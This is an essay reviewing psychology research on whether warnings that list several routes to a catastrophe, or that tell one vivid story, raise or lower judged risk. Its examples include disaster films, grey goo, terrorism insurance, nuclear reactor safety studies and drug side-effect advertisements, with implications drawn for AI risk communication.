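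This is the most useful result for judging what a multiple-route warning can do. When the planners estimated each route separately, their estimates added up to nearly four times the original figure, but going through the routes barely changed their answers about the danger as a whole. Only 11 of the 32 became more confident in the possibility they had just examined in detail. Those 11 included 8 of the 16 most experienced planners, so experience didn't protect against the effect.

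### Do the items need to differ?

In *Diversity Effects*, a set of experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis and colleagues kept the length of a list constant and changed how similar its items were. For example, some Italians judged the probability that a businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city" in the next month. Others read the same question with "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki". The researchers chose the cities so that the two lists were about equally typical and likely as destinations.

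They expected the varied list to bring more of Europe to mind, and it did lead to higher answers. In the first experiment, 86 people answered 12 such questions on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Their answers averaged 55% for the varied lists and 49% for the similar ones. In a second experiment with 131 people, the averages were 54% and 49%. In a third with 494 people, about cars and illnesses, the gap was again about 5 points.

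The first experiment also included a group who saw no examples. Compared with this group, people who saw the varied list gave a higher probability on average, and people who saw the similar list gave a lower one. The researchers had made no prediction about the no-examples group and left it out of the later experiments. Each group had about 30 people, so the result is only a hint that listing similar items can lower the judged probability compared with giving no list.

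The effect also appeared in a lottery with no vague categories, so people misreading the categories does not explain it. In that experiment, 297 people imagined someone who owned every ticket numbered above 50 in a lottery of 100 tickets. They rated how likely this person was to win with "#70, #72, #74 or any other of their lottery tickets", or with a version that named tickets 57, 74 and 89. The chance is 50% either way. On a six-point scale, the ratings averaged 3.68 for the closely spaced numbers and 3.98 for the spread-out ones.

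Nobody knows why variety has this effect. In the third experiment, people also had 45 seconds to write down as many further examples as they could. Those who had seen varied lists drew on slightly more subcategories (2.99 on average, compared with 2.76), but this did not account for their higher probability judgments. The number of examples they wrote down and how easy they found the task did not account for them either. Perhaps a varied group looks more like the whole category.

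If the result applies to AI, a warning that lists an engineered virus, an accidental war and an escaped AI system should make catastrophe seem more likely than a warning that lists three ways for a system to escape.

### Averaging instead of adding

Support theory assumes that each extra route adds support or leaves it unchanged. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found people breaking the simpler rule that "A or B" can't be less likely than A alone.

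In the second of their two studies, 174 students in Ohio ranked events by likelihood. One set included a peace treaty between Syria and Israel by the end of the year, a top-ten rating for Bill Cosby's television show, and the statement that one or the other would happen. Over 80% of the rankings in this study put an "or" statement below at least one of the events in it. Among students who thought one of the Syria and Cosby events was likely and the other unlikely, 78% ranked the "or" statement between the two.

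The students may have read "A or B" as "one of them, but not both", in which case the ranking could be correct. So Carlson and Yates gave some of them the wording "A or B, or both", which made no detectable difference. They concluded that people take a weighted average of the two events' probabilities. Someone who averages an 8% danger and a 2% danger will give an answer between 2% and 8%, whatever the weights. The correct answer is at least 8%, and is 10% if the two can't occur together.

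People who average the likelihoods of the listed routes judge the risk to be higher when a speaker adds a route that seems more likely than the others, and lower when the added route seems less likely. Research on drug advertising and on terrorism insurance has found related kinds of dilution. Averaging would explain why a speaker with one good argument might do better to give only that one.

It isn't clear how often people average when they hear a real warning. Earlier experiments disagreed, and some found few errors of this kind. Carlson and Yates also joined unrelated events, so their students had no obvious category in mind. Most people who read a list of AI dangers can see that the items belong to one category, which may make them less inclined to average.

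### When each route has its own number

Averaging becomes a bigger problem when a list gives a probability for each route, as in the Alzheimer's example from Karmarkar and Kupor's research. In 13 experiments, they found that people judge an outcome less likely when they learn the chance of each way it can happen. They called this the unlikelihood effect and argued that seeing low numbers makes people think "unlikely".

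Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, suspected that much of the effect came from bad arithmetic. Of the original scenarios, the one they studied most gives people a 58% chance of catching a new infection from a flea bite. Some participants read that all 58% comes from one type of flea. Others read that 8% comes from one type, 10% from another, and so on for seven types. All participants then marked how likely people were to get the infection "in total", on a slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely".

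Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed the data from the original experiments and found that most people who saw several numbers still answered near the correct total. A small group gave very low answers, which pulled down the average. In most of the experiments, the gap between conditions was concentrated among the lowest 10–30% of answers and shrank or vanished higher up.

They then ran six experiments of their own. In the first, they asked 200 people to explain their answers. Some had averaged the seven numbers, which gives about 8%. Among those who had seen seven numbers, 61% mentioned the 58% total, compared with 84% of those who had seen one number. The unlikelihood effect was large among people who didn't mention the total and absent among those who did. That fits the proposed explanation, but people might have invented a calculation afterwards to justify a low answer.

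Changing the task was a better test. The next three experiments used the flea scenario again, with about 400 people in each:

- With no help, the several-number group answered 0.70 standard deviations lower than the one-number group.
- With a pie chart of the numbers, the gap was 0.23. It disappeared when the researchers excluded people who couldn't recall the total.
- After a practice problem in which people had to add up the shares of a town's residents who owned different makes of car, there was no gap at all.

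The last two experiments used harder cases and had less success. In one, a lack of vitamin B12 harmed the immune system in 96% of people. One condition attributed the harm to a single protein, and the other to any one of 21 proteins, with chances of 2% to 8% each, without showing the total. The effect was 1.39 standard deviations without a pie chart and 0.87 with one. In the other experiment, an allergic inflammation had just two routes, with chances of 46% and 40%, and the text stated the total of 86%. The effect was still 0.85, and practice at adding reduced it only to 0.37.

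Calculation errors explain much of the unlikelihood effect but probably not all of it. It is hard to believe so many people would fail to add 46 and 40, especially with the answer in front of them. Karmarkar and Kupor may be right that smaller numbers also change how a risk feels. But in the original experiment that tested their explanation most directly, 77% of people listed no thoughts about the outcome being unlikely.

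The wording of the question also matters. In a supplementary experiment, Ingendahl and colleagues asked people separately how likely they were to catch the infection from a *specific* type of flea and from *any* type. The effect was strong for the first question and absent for the second, so some people who seem to underestimate the total risk may be giving a reasonable answer about one route. Someone who warns of several AI dangers could avoid both problems by stating one total and saying that it covers all the routes.

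### When people have to write the list themselves

A list can also fail to raise the judged risk because it is hard to complete. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz describes an example in *When Thinking Feels Difficult* (2005). He and a colleague asked male students to recall either three or eight things they did that increased their risk of heart disease. Among men without a family history of the disease, those who recalled eight rated their own risk lower, averaging 3.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for those who recalled three. Eight examples are more evidence of danger than three, but they are harder to recall, and the men seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that they didn't do many risky things.

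Men with a family history showed the opposite pattern, rating their risk at 4.6 after recalling three behaviours and 5.4 after recalling eight. Schwarz explains that people with a personal reason to think carefully pay attention to what they recall, while others go by how easy it was to recall. A worried audience may therefore treat a long list as more evidence of danger, while an indifferent audience may treat the effort of producing it as evidence against the danger.

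The feeling of effort seems to change people's judgments even when the number of thoughts is the same. Schwarz and his colleagues found this when testing another explanation, that the men without a family history had run out of good examples and padded their lists with weak ones. They told people how a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal had ended and asked how likely they would have thought that outcome beforehand. People who first listed two ways it could have ended differently said 54%, while people who listed ten said 68%. In a follow-up, everyone listed five thoughts, and some furrowed their brows while writing, which makes thinking feel harder. Those who did gave the actual outcome a 69% chance after listing ways it could have been different, and 38% after listing reasons why it had to happen.

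Reading a list takes much less effort than writing one, so these results don't imply that a newspaper article listing ten AI dangers will reassure its readers. They are more relevant to a workshop or debate in which someone asks the audience to think of ten. They are also relevant to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's challenge to sceptics to explain how humanity would survive. A sceptic who struggles to find a fourth answer may begin to think survival less likely, even if the first three were good.

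### Which way a list pushes the judgment

Much of the apparent conflict between support theory and the unlikelihood effect comes from a difference in who supplies the probabilities. In a typical test of support theory, the researcher names the routes and people judge how likely each one is, so a name can remind them of a route they had overlooked. In the unlikelihood experiments, the researcher also supplies the probabilities, which fixes the total. The list then gives people no reason to judge the risk higher than that total, but several chances to judge it lower.

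A list should therefore raise the judged probability of a danger most when it names plausible routes that people had neglected and describes them in words, without a small percentage beside each. It also helps if the routes are clearly different. AI catastrophe seems a good candidate for this effect because it has no familiar set of causes like those of a heart attack. But for the same reason, people may find some of the routes far-fetched, and atypical examples with little support tend to lower the estimate.

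Listing routes adds little when people already have them in mind. Extra detail within the branches of the car diagram made hardly any difference, and most of Hill's planners did not become more confident after going through the routes one by one. Even when naming routes raises the judged risk, the effect on the overall estimate can be modest. The estimated chance that the hunter had left the search area rose by 3 percentage points, while the estimates for the separate routes added up to 53 points more than the original estimate. A pollster who asks about an engineered virus, an accidental war and an escaped system in three separate questions and adds up the answers could therefore report a far higher risk than one who names all three in a single question.

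Judged risk is most likely to fall when the list contains weak items that people average with the strong ones, when it gives small numbers without a clear total, or when people struggle to produce it themselves. Items that are too similar may also lower it, though the evidence comes from one small comparison. None of these experiments covered an unprecedented catastrophe. Apart from the brain scans and the men's plans to change their habits, they provide little evidence on whether a longer list makes people want to act on a danger.

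## What happened when other hazards became known through one dramatic story?

Disaster films show how a vivid story affects people outside the laboratory, who choose to watch it and have other things to think about the next day. Researchers have learned most from *The Day After Tomorrow*, which 20th Century Fox released in about 80 countries in May 2004. In the film, global warming shuts down an ocean current that carries heat across the North Atlantic. Soon a huge wave floods Manhattan and a new ice age begins in the northern hemisphere.

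Before the film's release, many environmental activists hoped it would win support for climate policy, while many climate scientists feared that audiences would dismiss the whole issue. Research teams in Britain, Germany and the United States studied how it affected audiences.

### More concern, lower odds

*Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of 301 cinema-goers in Norwich, England, who completed nearly identical questionnaires before and straight after a film. Their average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. But their average rating of how likely they were to experience climate change in their own lifetimes fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale.

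Both changes were statistically significant but small. About 61% of viewers rated their concern the same both times, 26% rated it higher and 12% rated it lower. The paper's abstract describes the second result as a fall in belief in "extreme events", but the question was about climate change in general. The result therefore suggests that a far-fetched story reduced how likely viewers thought the wider danger was.

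Eleven of the viewers joined discussion groups a month later. One asked how anyone could "freeze the world in a day". Another complained that the film gave no clue where the truth ended "and Hollywood started". Many found the events unbelievable but said the film had made them think.

Concern about radioactive waste and species loss also rose, although the film was about neither. Concern about terrorism, AIDS and genetically modified food hardly changed. Lowe and colleagues suggest that people see environmental problems as connected. If so, the film may have left viewers uneasy about what humans do to the planet without convincing them of anything specific about the climate.

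*Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) found a sharper split in Germany. It compared the answers that 1,118 people in six cities gave before and after the film. The share who called a change in the global climate "very probable" fell from 41.8% to 25.7%. Most of those who became less certain moved only to "rather probable", and the share who thought climate change improbable rose only from 9% to 11%.

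The same people did not come to see climate change as less dangerous. About 56% called it extremely dangerous to humanity both times, and the share who called it extremely dangerous to Germany rose from 22% to 32%. So people were probably not just giving lower answers to everything the second time.

Viewers also became more hopeful. The share who thought humanity could still hold back climate change rose from 45% to 55%, even though in the film it is already too late to do so. When asked for the film's main message, 82% chose the option about saving the climate to avoid disaster, and only about 10% chose the option that nothing could be done.

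### An unusual example of global warming

Reusswig and colleagues think the film clashed with viewers' existing picture of climate change. Most expected slow warming that would mainly hurt distant countries, but the film showed a sudden freeze in New York. This mismatch may have made climate change seem less certain to them.

An ice age is a very unusual example of global warming, just as horses were an unusual example of pets that a child might hate. Mentioning horses lowered the estimate only when they were named in the question itself. The German question about probability didn't mention an ice age, so a two-hour film may lower estimates even when the question doesn't name the example, which a single word on a list did not do.

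The film may also have drawn attention away from other dangers. Reusswig and colleagues gave viewers a list of 11 consequences of climate change and asked which were the most dangerous. After the film, the share choosing cold waves rose by 20 percentage points and the share choosing rising seas by 11. Fewer people chose heat, drought, food shortages, pests or the loss of species, none of which the film covers.

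People ticked about the same number of boxes each time, so those who added cold waves had to drop something else. This may be why the story appears to have crowded out the other hazards. Crowding out also doesn't explain all the answers, since fewer people chose flooding after watching Manhattan go under water.

Four in five viewers said that the film exaggerated but had a reliable scientific basis, and only 10% called it pure fiction. After seeing it, a third of those who called it fiction thought climate change improbable, compared with 9% of those who said the film exaggerated. Finding the story silly may have made people doubt the danger, but people who already doubted climate change would also have been quicker to call the film fiction.

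### Why the American results look different

Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale University's programme on climate change communication, ran national surveys a week before the American release of the film *The Day After Tomorrow*, three weeks after it and four months later. He reports in an essay, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not seen the film. Over 80% of viewers expected global warming to bring more intense weather within 50 years, again compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to believe that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or start an ice age.

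In the United States, viewers of the film were more concerned about climate change and judged it more likely. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, Leiserowitz had planned to test whether the film would change the judged likelihood and severity of climate change, so he chose these measures in advance.

| | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 301 people before and after the film | 1,118 people before and after the film | Viewers and non-viewers in national surveys |
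| Concern or perceived danger | Rose slightly | Unchanged for humanity, rose for Germany | Higher among viewers |
| Judged likelihood | Fell slightly | Fell | Higher among viewers |
| Action | 44% said afterwards that they would do more than before | Fewer people wanted to wait for more certainty (25% before, 20% after) | Viewers supported climate policy more and were more willing to change their behaviour |

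The difference between the countries may come mostly from the method. Leiserowitz compared people who had chosen to see the film with people who hadn't, and the first group may already have been more worried. He adjusted for demographic and political differences, but he couldn't adjust for differences the survey didn't measure.

The share of viewers drawn by an interest in the subject varies from place to place. Only 5% of the Norwich viewers said they had come because of an interest in climate or environmental films, whereas 36% of the German viewers gave an interest in the climate as a reason. News is less likely to reach uninterested people. PreventionWeb's *Climate change on television reaches the engaged but misses distant audiences* describes a study of 23,478 hours of German television, in which 2.2% of airtime dealt with climate issues, mostly in news formats, so people with little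 interest in the subject rarely came across it. The study covered 20 broadcasters in autumn 2022 and included a survey of 1,445 people, according to the German science news service idw. A blockbuster can reach some of those people, which is a reason to make one even if its average effect is small.

Surveying the same people before and after the film avoids the problem that those who choose to see it may differ from those who don't. But both European studies were weakened by the lack of a control group that answered twice without seeing the film. Reusswig and colleagues say they gave up on having one for lack of time and money.

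The questions differed too. The Europeans judged climate change as a whole, while some of the American questions were about events in the film. Someone could leave the cinema thinking an ice age more likely than before and climate change in general less certain without contradicting themselves, although the two answers would be hard to reconcile if they thought only climate change could cause the ice age.

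Prior beliefs may also have mattered. Nine in ten of the Germans already thought climate change was probable, so the film could add little to their beliefs except a strange new version of it. For Americans who had never thought about how warming could hurt them, the film may have supplied a cause they hadn't considered, as the invasion of Poland did for the forecasters in 1982. The surveys can't test this explanation because no team asked all the same questions in both countries.

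A film can raise concern among its viewers without changing national opinion much. Leiserowitz estimates that about 10% of Americans saw the film. Even if seeing it caused the whole 11-point gap in concern between viewers and non-viewers, it would have raised the national figure by only about one point.

Gallup found that the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose by 10 points between 2004 and 2006, then by another five to reach 41% in March 2007. This only returned it to about its 2000 level. Hurricane Katrina and Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* both came during this period, so the film can't be credited with much of the rise.

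### How long the effect lasts

Participants in the Norwich discussion groups said their sense of urgency had faded within a month. One admitted that the concern would go away "until the next thing triggers it". Interest in the facts was brief as well. Philip Solomon Hart and Leiserowitz found that visits to websites about global warming increased from 10 days before the film's release until 19 days after it. Two of the organisations that had built special pages for the film missed the first week of extra visitors because they waited until the release date to launch them.

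The doubts may have lasted longer than the fear. Reusswig and colleagues telephoned some of their viewers about four weeks later. Of the 99 people who answered the question about probability all three times, 48 called climate change very probable before the film, 30 did straight after it, and 33 did on the telephone. Campaigners would find it awkward if the fear wore off and the doubt stayed. But the evidence that the fear faded comes from 11 people in Norwich, and the evidence that the doubt lasted comes from 99 volunteers in Germany.

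The effect of hopeful stories also fades. MOIN Filmförderung's *climate visions for a better future* (2026), from a film fund in northern Germany, describes a study with three groups of viewers. Two groups saw hopeful clips about the environment, and the third saw only a presentation of the problems. Those who saw the hopeful clips were more motivated to protect the environment at first, but two weeks later the three groups were almost equally motivated. Daniel Possler, one of the researchers, suggests giving viewers something to do right after a film, such as joining a group or applying for local funding.

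Audiences also know that a film, unlike a warning, is made to entertain. One person in Norwich said that the same story from the BBC would have made them wonder how serious it was. Viewers don't expect Hollywood to pick the most likely form of climate change, so an absurd film does less damage to the scientists' case than a weak story from a researcher would. A scenario offered as a sincere warning could therefore change people's estimates of how likely the danger is more than a film does, raising them if people believe the scenario and lowering them if they don't.

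### A nuclear war on television

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* when the ABC network broadcast it in November 1983. The film follows farmers, doctors and airmen in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear war. None of the characters takes a political position, but the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists it would show that President Reagan was lying about people's chances of surviving. Groups that wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals organised viewing parties and produced discussion guides.

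Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast of the film *The Day After* and again afterwards. In the second survey, people gave themselves a lower chance of surviving a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in activities against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film. This is odd if people act only when they think it will work, though it is easy to say that one intends to join a campaign.

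Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak credit the public controversy around it, which is plausible because newspapers and campaigners had discussed the film for weeks. But American nuclear missiles also began to arrive in West Germany that month, and a survey without an unaffected group can't separate the film's effect from that of other frightening news.

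Americans had shared one dominant picture of nuclear war for decades before the film. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies of how people thought about it. The typical American imagined complete destruction, with burning buildings and nobody left. The share who rated their own chances of survival as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% by the 1980s.

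Despite this terrible picture, most people surveyed said they seldom worried about nuclear war. On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of one in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. While 77% supported a freeze by both sides, hardly any wrote to a politician, signed a petition or joined a group. Fiske compares them to a friend with cancer who has a one-in-three chance of dying and carries on as usual.

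One reason may be that people didn't expect their actions to have any effect. Fiske also points out that most people do little about any political issue beyond voting, if that. High judged probability, strong support for a policy and almost no action can evidently exist in the same person for years. (Nuclear weapons are an easier case than AI in one respect, since everyone knew from Hiroshima that the bombs worked and could destroy a city.)

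### Alarming messages in 63 countries

Researchers can randomly assign people to short messages, though they can't randomly assign half the population to see a film. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 brief interventions or a control group. One intervention described the effects of climate change in gloomy terms to stir up negative emotions.

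The gloomy message did more than any other to make people willing to share information about climate change on social media, raising it by 12.1%. It did not come top for anything else:

- Belief in climate change rose most, by 2.3%, when the researchers made the problem feel closer to people's own lives.
- Support for climate policy rose most, by 2.6%, when people wrote a letter to someone in a future generation.
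- No intervention got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several, including the gloomy message, made them do less.

Effects of 2% or 3% are small, but the messages took only minutes, and belief in climate change already averaged about 86% on the study's scale, which left limited room for larger effects. A new danger that few people have a settled view on might leave more room for change in either direction.

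The gap between sharing and belief could help explain how a debate comes to center on one frightening story. People may be much more likely to share an alarming message than to be persuaded by it, so it spreads widely but changes few minds. This explanation goes beyond what the experiment tested, because the gloomy message gave facts about many effects of climate change. The study tested the effect of alarm but did not compare a single scenario with a list.

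The drop in effort is harder to explain. Fear might make a small good deed seem pointless, or upsetting reading might leave people with less patience for a dull task. Either way, the gloomy message increased sharing but reduced the number of trees, so whether it seemed to succeed depends on which result was measured.

### Grey goo

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, nearly became known for a single imagined catastrophe called "grey goo". In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He warned that if they escaped and could feed on ordinary matter, they might spread like pollen and reduce all life to dust within days.

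The idea of grey goo reached a wide audience around 2000. The computer scientist Bill Joy discussed it in a widely read essay in *Wired* magazine, and in Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* (2002) a swarm of tiny robots hunts the heroes. In 2003 British headlines announced that Prince Charles feared grey goo. He wrote the following year that he had never used the expression and didn't believe in the scenario. He had wanted to raise other questions about the technology, but the press reported his concerns as the already familiar fear of grey goo.

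In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, a report for the British government. An annex on grey goo found no evidence that anyone could build the self-replicating machines it would require in the foreseeable future. The main text dealt with less dramatic dangers. Factories were starting to make loose particles and tubes so small that they might harm people who breathed them in. The report recommended that regulators treat these as new chemicals and that companies avoid releasing them until more was known.

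In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that factories built from molecular machines would not need anything that could copy itself and move around on its own. Someone could still build a dangerous self-copying machine on purpose, so they wanted a ban, but they thought building one would be difficult and that there would be little reason to try. They were more worried about new weapons and an arms race. Drexler also said that year that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

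Both replies separated grey goo from the rest of the danger. The Royal Society named the particles, which gave readers who knew only of grey goo another danger to judge. Drexler had the harder job because he was putting less emphasis on his own story while asking the same audience to take his next warning seriously.

Surveys suggest that the story gripped journalists more than the public. In a poll of about 1,000 people for the Royal Society's report, two years after *Prey*, only 29% had heard of nanotechnology and 19% could offer any definition of it. Among those who could, 68% thought it would improve life and 4% thought it would make things worse, so grey goo had evidently not turned them against it.

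In *Public perceptions about nanotechnology*, Cobb and Macoubrie (2004) asked 1,536 adults in the United States which of five possible risks was the most important to avoid. About 32% chose the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices, 24% an arms race, 19% breathing in particles that build up in the body, and 14% economic disruption. The uncontrolled spread of self-copying robots came last, with 12%.

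People who heard all five risks together ranked the most spectacular one lowest. Most of them knew little or nothing about nanotechnology, so they were probably judging the descriptions they had just heard, and spying and arms races were already familiar. We can't tell from the ranking what they would have said without the list. If the interviewers had asked an open question about the dangers of nanotechnology, the few who had read *Prey* might have thought of the robots first, and most of the others might have had no answer.

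## What happened when other hazards were presented as a list of possible failures?

How much people will pay for insurance can depend on whether the policy names a cause. Hogarth (2002), in *Insurance and safety after September 11, 2001*, describes a study that Eric Johnson, Howard Kunreuther and two colleagues published in 1993. People offered an average of about $14 for flight life insurance covering death from "terrorist acts", compared with about $12 for insurance covering death from "all possible causes".

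An insurance policy that covers any cause pays out whenever a terrorism policy would, and also after an engine failure or a pilot's mistake, so it must be worth at least as much. According to Hogarth, naming terrorism made it stand out in people's minds.

In this result, one vivid cause outweighed the whole category that contains it, which suggests that a single story can raise perceived risk more than a broad warning. But "all possible causes" doesn't name any, so people had to think of engine failures and storms themselves. A list might have brought these to mind. Another comparison in the same research came closer to testing a list. People offered more for hospital insurance that covered "any disease or accident" than for insurance that covered a hospital stay "for any reason", although the second policy would also cover other stays, such as those for childbirth.

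The offers were hypothetical, and they don't directly measure how likely people thought the events were. Someone may pay extra for terrorism cover because terrorism is so unpleasant to think about, without believing that it is the most likely way to die on a plane.

### The danger that insurers forgot to exclude

Insurance companies can neglect an unnamed danger too. Kunreuther and Pauly (2012), in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, explain that early property policies listed the causes of damage they covered. From the 1930s insurers moved to "all-perils" policies, which cover every cause not listed as an exclusion. These policies typically excluded floods, earthquakes and wars but not terrorism, so until September 2001 American insurers charged almost nothing to cover it.

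Insurers had some warning about terrorism. The bombing of the World Trade Center in 1993 killed six people and cost insurers $725 million, and private insurers in South Africa and Northern Ireland had stopped covering terrorism in the 1970s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers about $40 billion, American insurers excluded terrorism from many commercial policies or charged very high prices for it. Hogarth describes an airport operator in the Midwest whose liability premium rose by 280% for a new policy that excluded war and terrorism. For another $1 million, the insurer offered $50 million of that cover, a tenth of what the operator needed.

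In principle, an insurer can price an all-perils policy by adding two probabilities, one for the causes it has identified and one for everything else. Kunreuther and Pauly found no evidence that insurers do this. They suggest that companies ignored any danger whose probability seemed below some threshold, and so treated a small chance of a huge loss as zero. This resembles the error of the mechanics who gave too little weight to causes missing from a diagram of car failures, except that the insurers had their own money at stake.

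The attacks were also new evidence about terrorism, so the jump in prices doesn't isolate the effect of naming a danger. Even an insurer that had always accounted for terrorism would have had reason in 2001 to raise its estimate, and to fear a single event that produced thousands of claims. Hogarth points out that people's sense of risk can also rise when only their awareness has changed, and that better airport security may even have made the world safer after the attacks while reminding everyone of the danger.

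### A list meant to put nuclear power in proportion

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, a multimillion-dollar attempt to work out how likely a serious reactor accident was. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his team began with possible first failures, such as a broken pipe, and asked at each stage whether the next safety system would work. They multiplied the chances along each sequence to get the probability of that accident, then added up the sequences to get a total. They estimated that a given reactor's fuel would melt about once in 20,000 years, and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. The summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites.

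In surveys that Slovic and colleagues describe, opponents of nuclear power expected a serious accident within their lifetimes and thought it could kill hundreds of thousands of people, or even millions. They did not feel the same dread about medical X-rays, which also expose people to radiation. Slovic and colleagues suggest that this is because people associate nuclear power with nuclear weapons.

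Critics could doubt the study's numbers without sharing that picture. One objection was that the team might have left out important ways for an accident to start, which would make the total too low. Another was that safety systems meant to back each other up could fail together. If two pumps each fail once in 100 attempts and fail independently, both will fail once in 10,000. But if a single event disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts, they will fail together about ten times as often as calculated. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. One occurred at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, when a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that damaged the cables of several safety systems.

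The physicist John Holdren objected more generally that nuclear plants are so complicated that the chance of a serious error in the analysis is far larger than the tiny accident probabilities it produces. Suppose a calculation gives an accident a one-in-a-million chance per year, but there is a 1% chance that the analysts missed something that makes the real figure one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from what isn't on the list.

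In 1978 a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's advances but was "certain" that the study understated its margins of error, though the committee could not tell by how much. It blamed scant data and poor statistics. Slovic and colleagues add a psychological reason. The study set its ranges with a procedure that makes people overconfident in experiments. In those experiments, when people give a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the true value falls outside it in 20–50% of cases.

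Readers of a long technical list have trouble noticing what is missing. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, report that people judged a diagram of car failures about equally complete whether they saw all of it or a version with half the causes removed. Most people know far more about cars than about reactors, so they could also mistake an incomplete list of reactor accidents for a complete one.

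The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The accident made the meteorite comparison seem too reassuring. But it helped the study's reputation among engineers, because Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human mistakes mattered more than the sudden large-pipe break that had preoccupied regulators. According to Slovic and colleagues, some members of the public thought the accident proved that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others took it as proof that the safety systems worked.

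### Can a reassuring list frighten people?

Slovic and colleagues warned in 1980 that any discussion of nuclear accidents, even a reassuring one, might make accidents easier to imagine and so raise the perceived risk. They imagined an engineer defending a plan to bury nuclear waste in a salt bed by going through the ways radioactivity could escape and explaining how unlikely each one is. A listener might come away thinking, "I didn't realize there were that many things that could go wrong."

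Slovic and colleagues' real example was recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In the 1970s leading researchers publicly raised the remote possibility that newly created organisms could escape and cause harm. People first praised the researchers for their sense of responsibility. According to a 1978 account that Slovic and colleagues quote, speculation then spread and "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received". Many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, some turned against the scientists who had raised them, and the leaders of the field soon regretted having spoken.

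This history is weak evidence that lists frighten people, because the scientists were announcing a danger while the engineer is trying to dismiss one, and because the account doesn't measure public opinion before and after. The account also suggests that the most frightening scenarios received most of the attention. If so, people began with a range of possible harms and ended up discussing a few dramatic ones.

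Slovic and colleagues didn't report a test of the salt-bed example. Their closest evidence was the second car study, in which people who saw more causes of failure judged a car more likely to fail. But nobody had tried to reassure those people by explaining how rare each cause was. A direct test would randomly assign some listeners to hear only that the waste site is very safe, and others to hear the same assurance along with each possible leak and its probability. The later flea-bite experiments suggest that low probabilities beside each item could make the second group less worried, provided the numbers don't surprise them. If so, the engineer's list would be most likely to backfire with people who had never thought the waste could leak.

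### Why dry mouth can make a drug seem safer

American drug commercials often list side effects that range from suicidal thoughts to constipation. Regulators require these lists to keep patients informed, but *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) found, in six experiments with 3,059 Americans, that the minor side effects make the serious ones seem less alarming.

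The first experiment used a real commercial for the depression drug Cymbalta. Half the participants heard the full 78 seconds, and the others heard a version three seconds shorter, without the minor side effects of nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Later experiments used printed material about other drugs, again with or without the minor side effects. Participants rated the severity of the side effects on a seven-point scale.

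| Drug and format | People | Serious side effects only | Serious and minor side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio commercial | 804 | 5.62 | 5.43 |
| Lunesta, printed advertisement | 400 | 4.41 | 4.09 |
| Abilify, one-page table of benefits and harms | 399 | 5.74 | 5.33 |
| Concerta, advertising text | 452 | 5.47 | 5.13 |
| Xylopinol, an invented sleeping drug | 400 | 5.85 | 5.52 |

The longer list produced the lower rating every time. The effect was small, averaging 0.285 standard deviations across six comparisons, including one that isn't in the table.

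Sivanathan and Kakkar attribute the drop in ratings to dilution, in which weak items reduce the impact of strong ones because people average them. Suppose someone rates each of Xylopinol's four serious side effects, such as memory loss and severe liver problems, at 6 out of 7. Adding headache and dry mouth, each rated 2, would lower the average from 6 to about 4.7. The actual ratings fell by only a third of a point, so either people gave the minor side effects much less weight than the serious ones or only some people averaged at all.

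People who heard the full Cymbalta commercial remembered more of the serious side effects than those who heard the shorter version (3.2 against 2.8 on average), which suggests that they hadn't stopped listening to the long list. Among people who heard the shorter version, those who remembered more of the serious side effects also thought the drug was more severe, but there was no such link among those who heard the full version.

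The best support for averaging comes from a third group of 204 people in the Xylopinol experiment. They saw all six side effects, with the serious ones in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black. Their average rating was 5.84, almost the same as for the serious effects alone. A regulator could therefore list every side effect and avoid the dilution by making the serious ones stand out.

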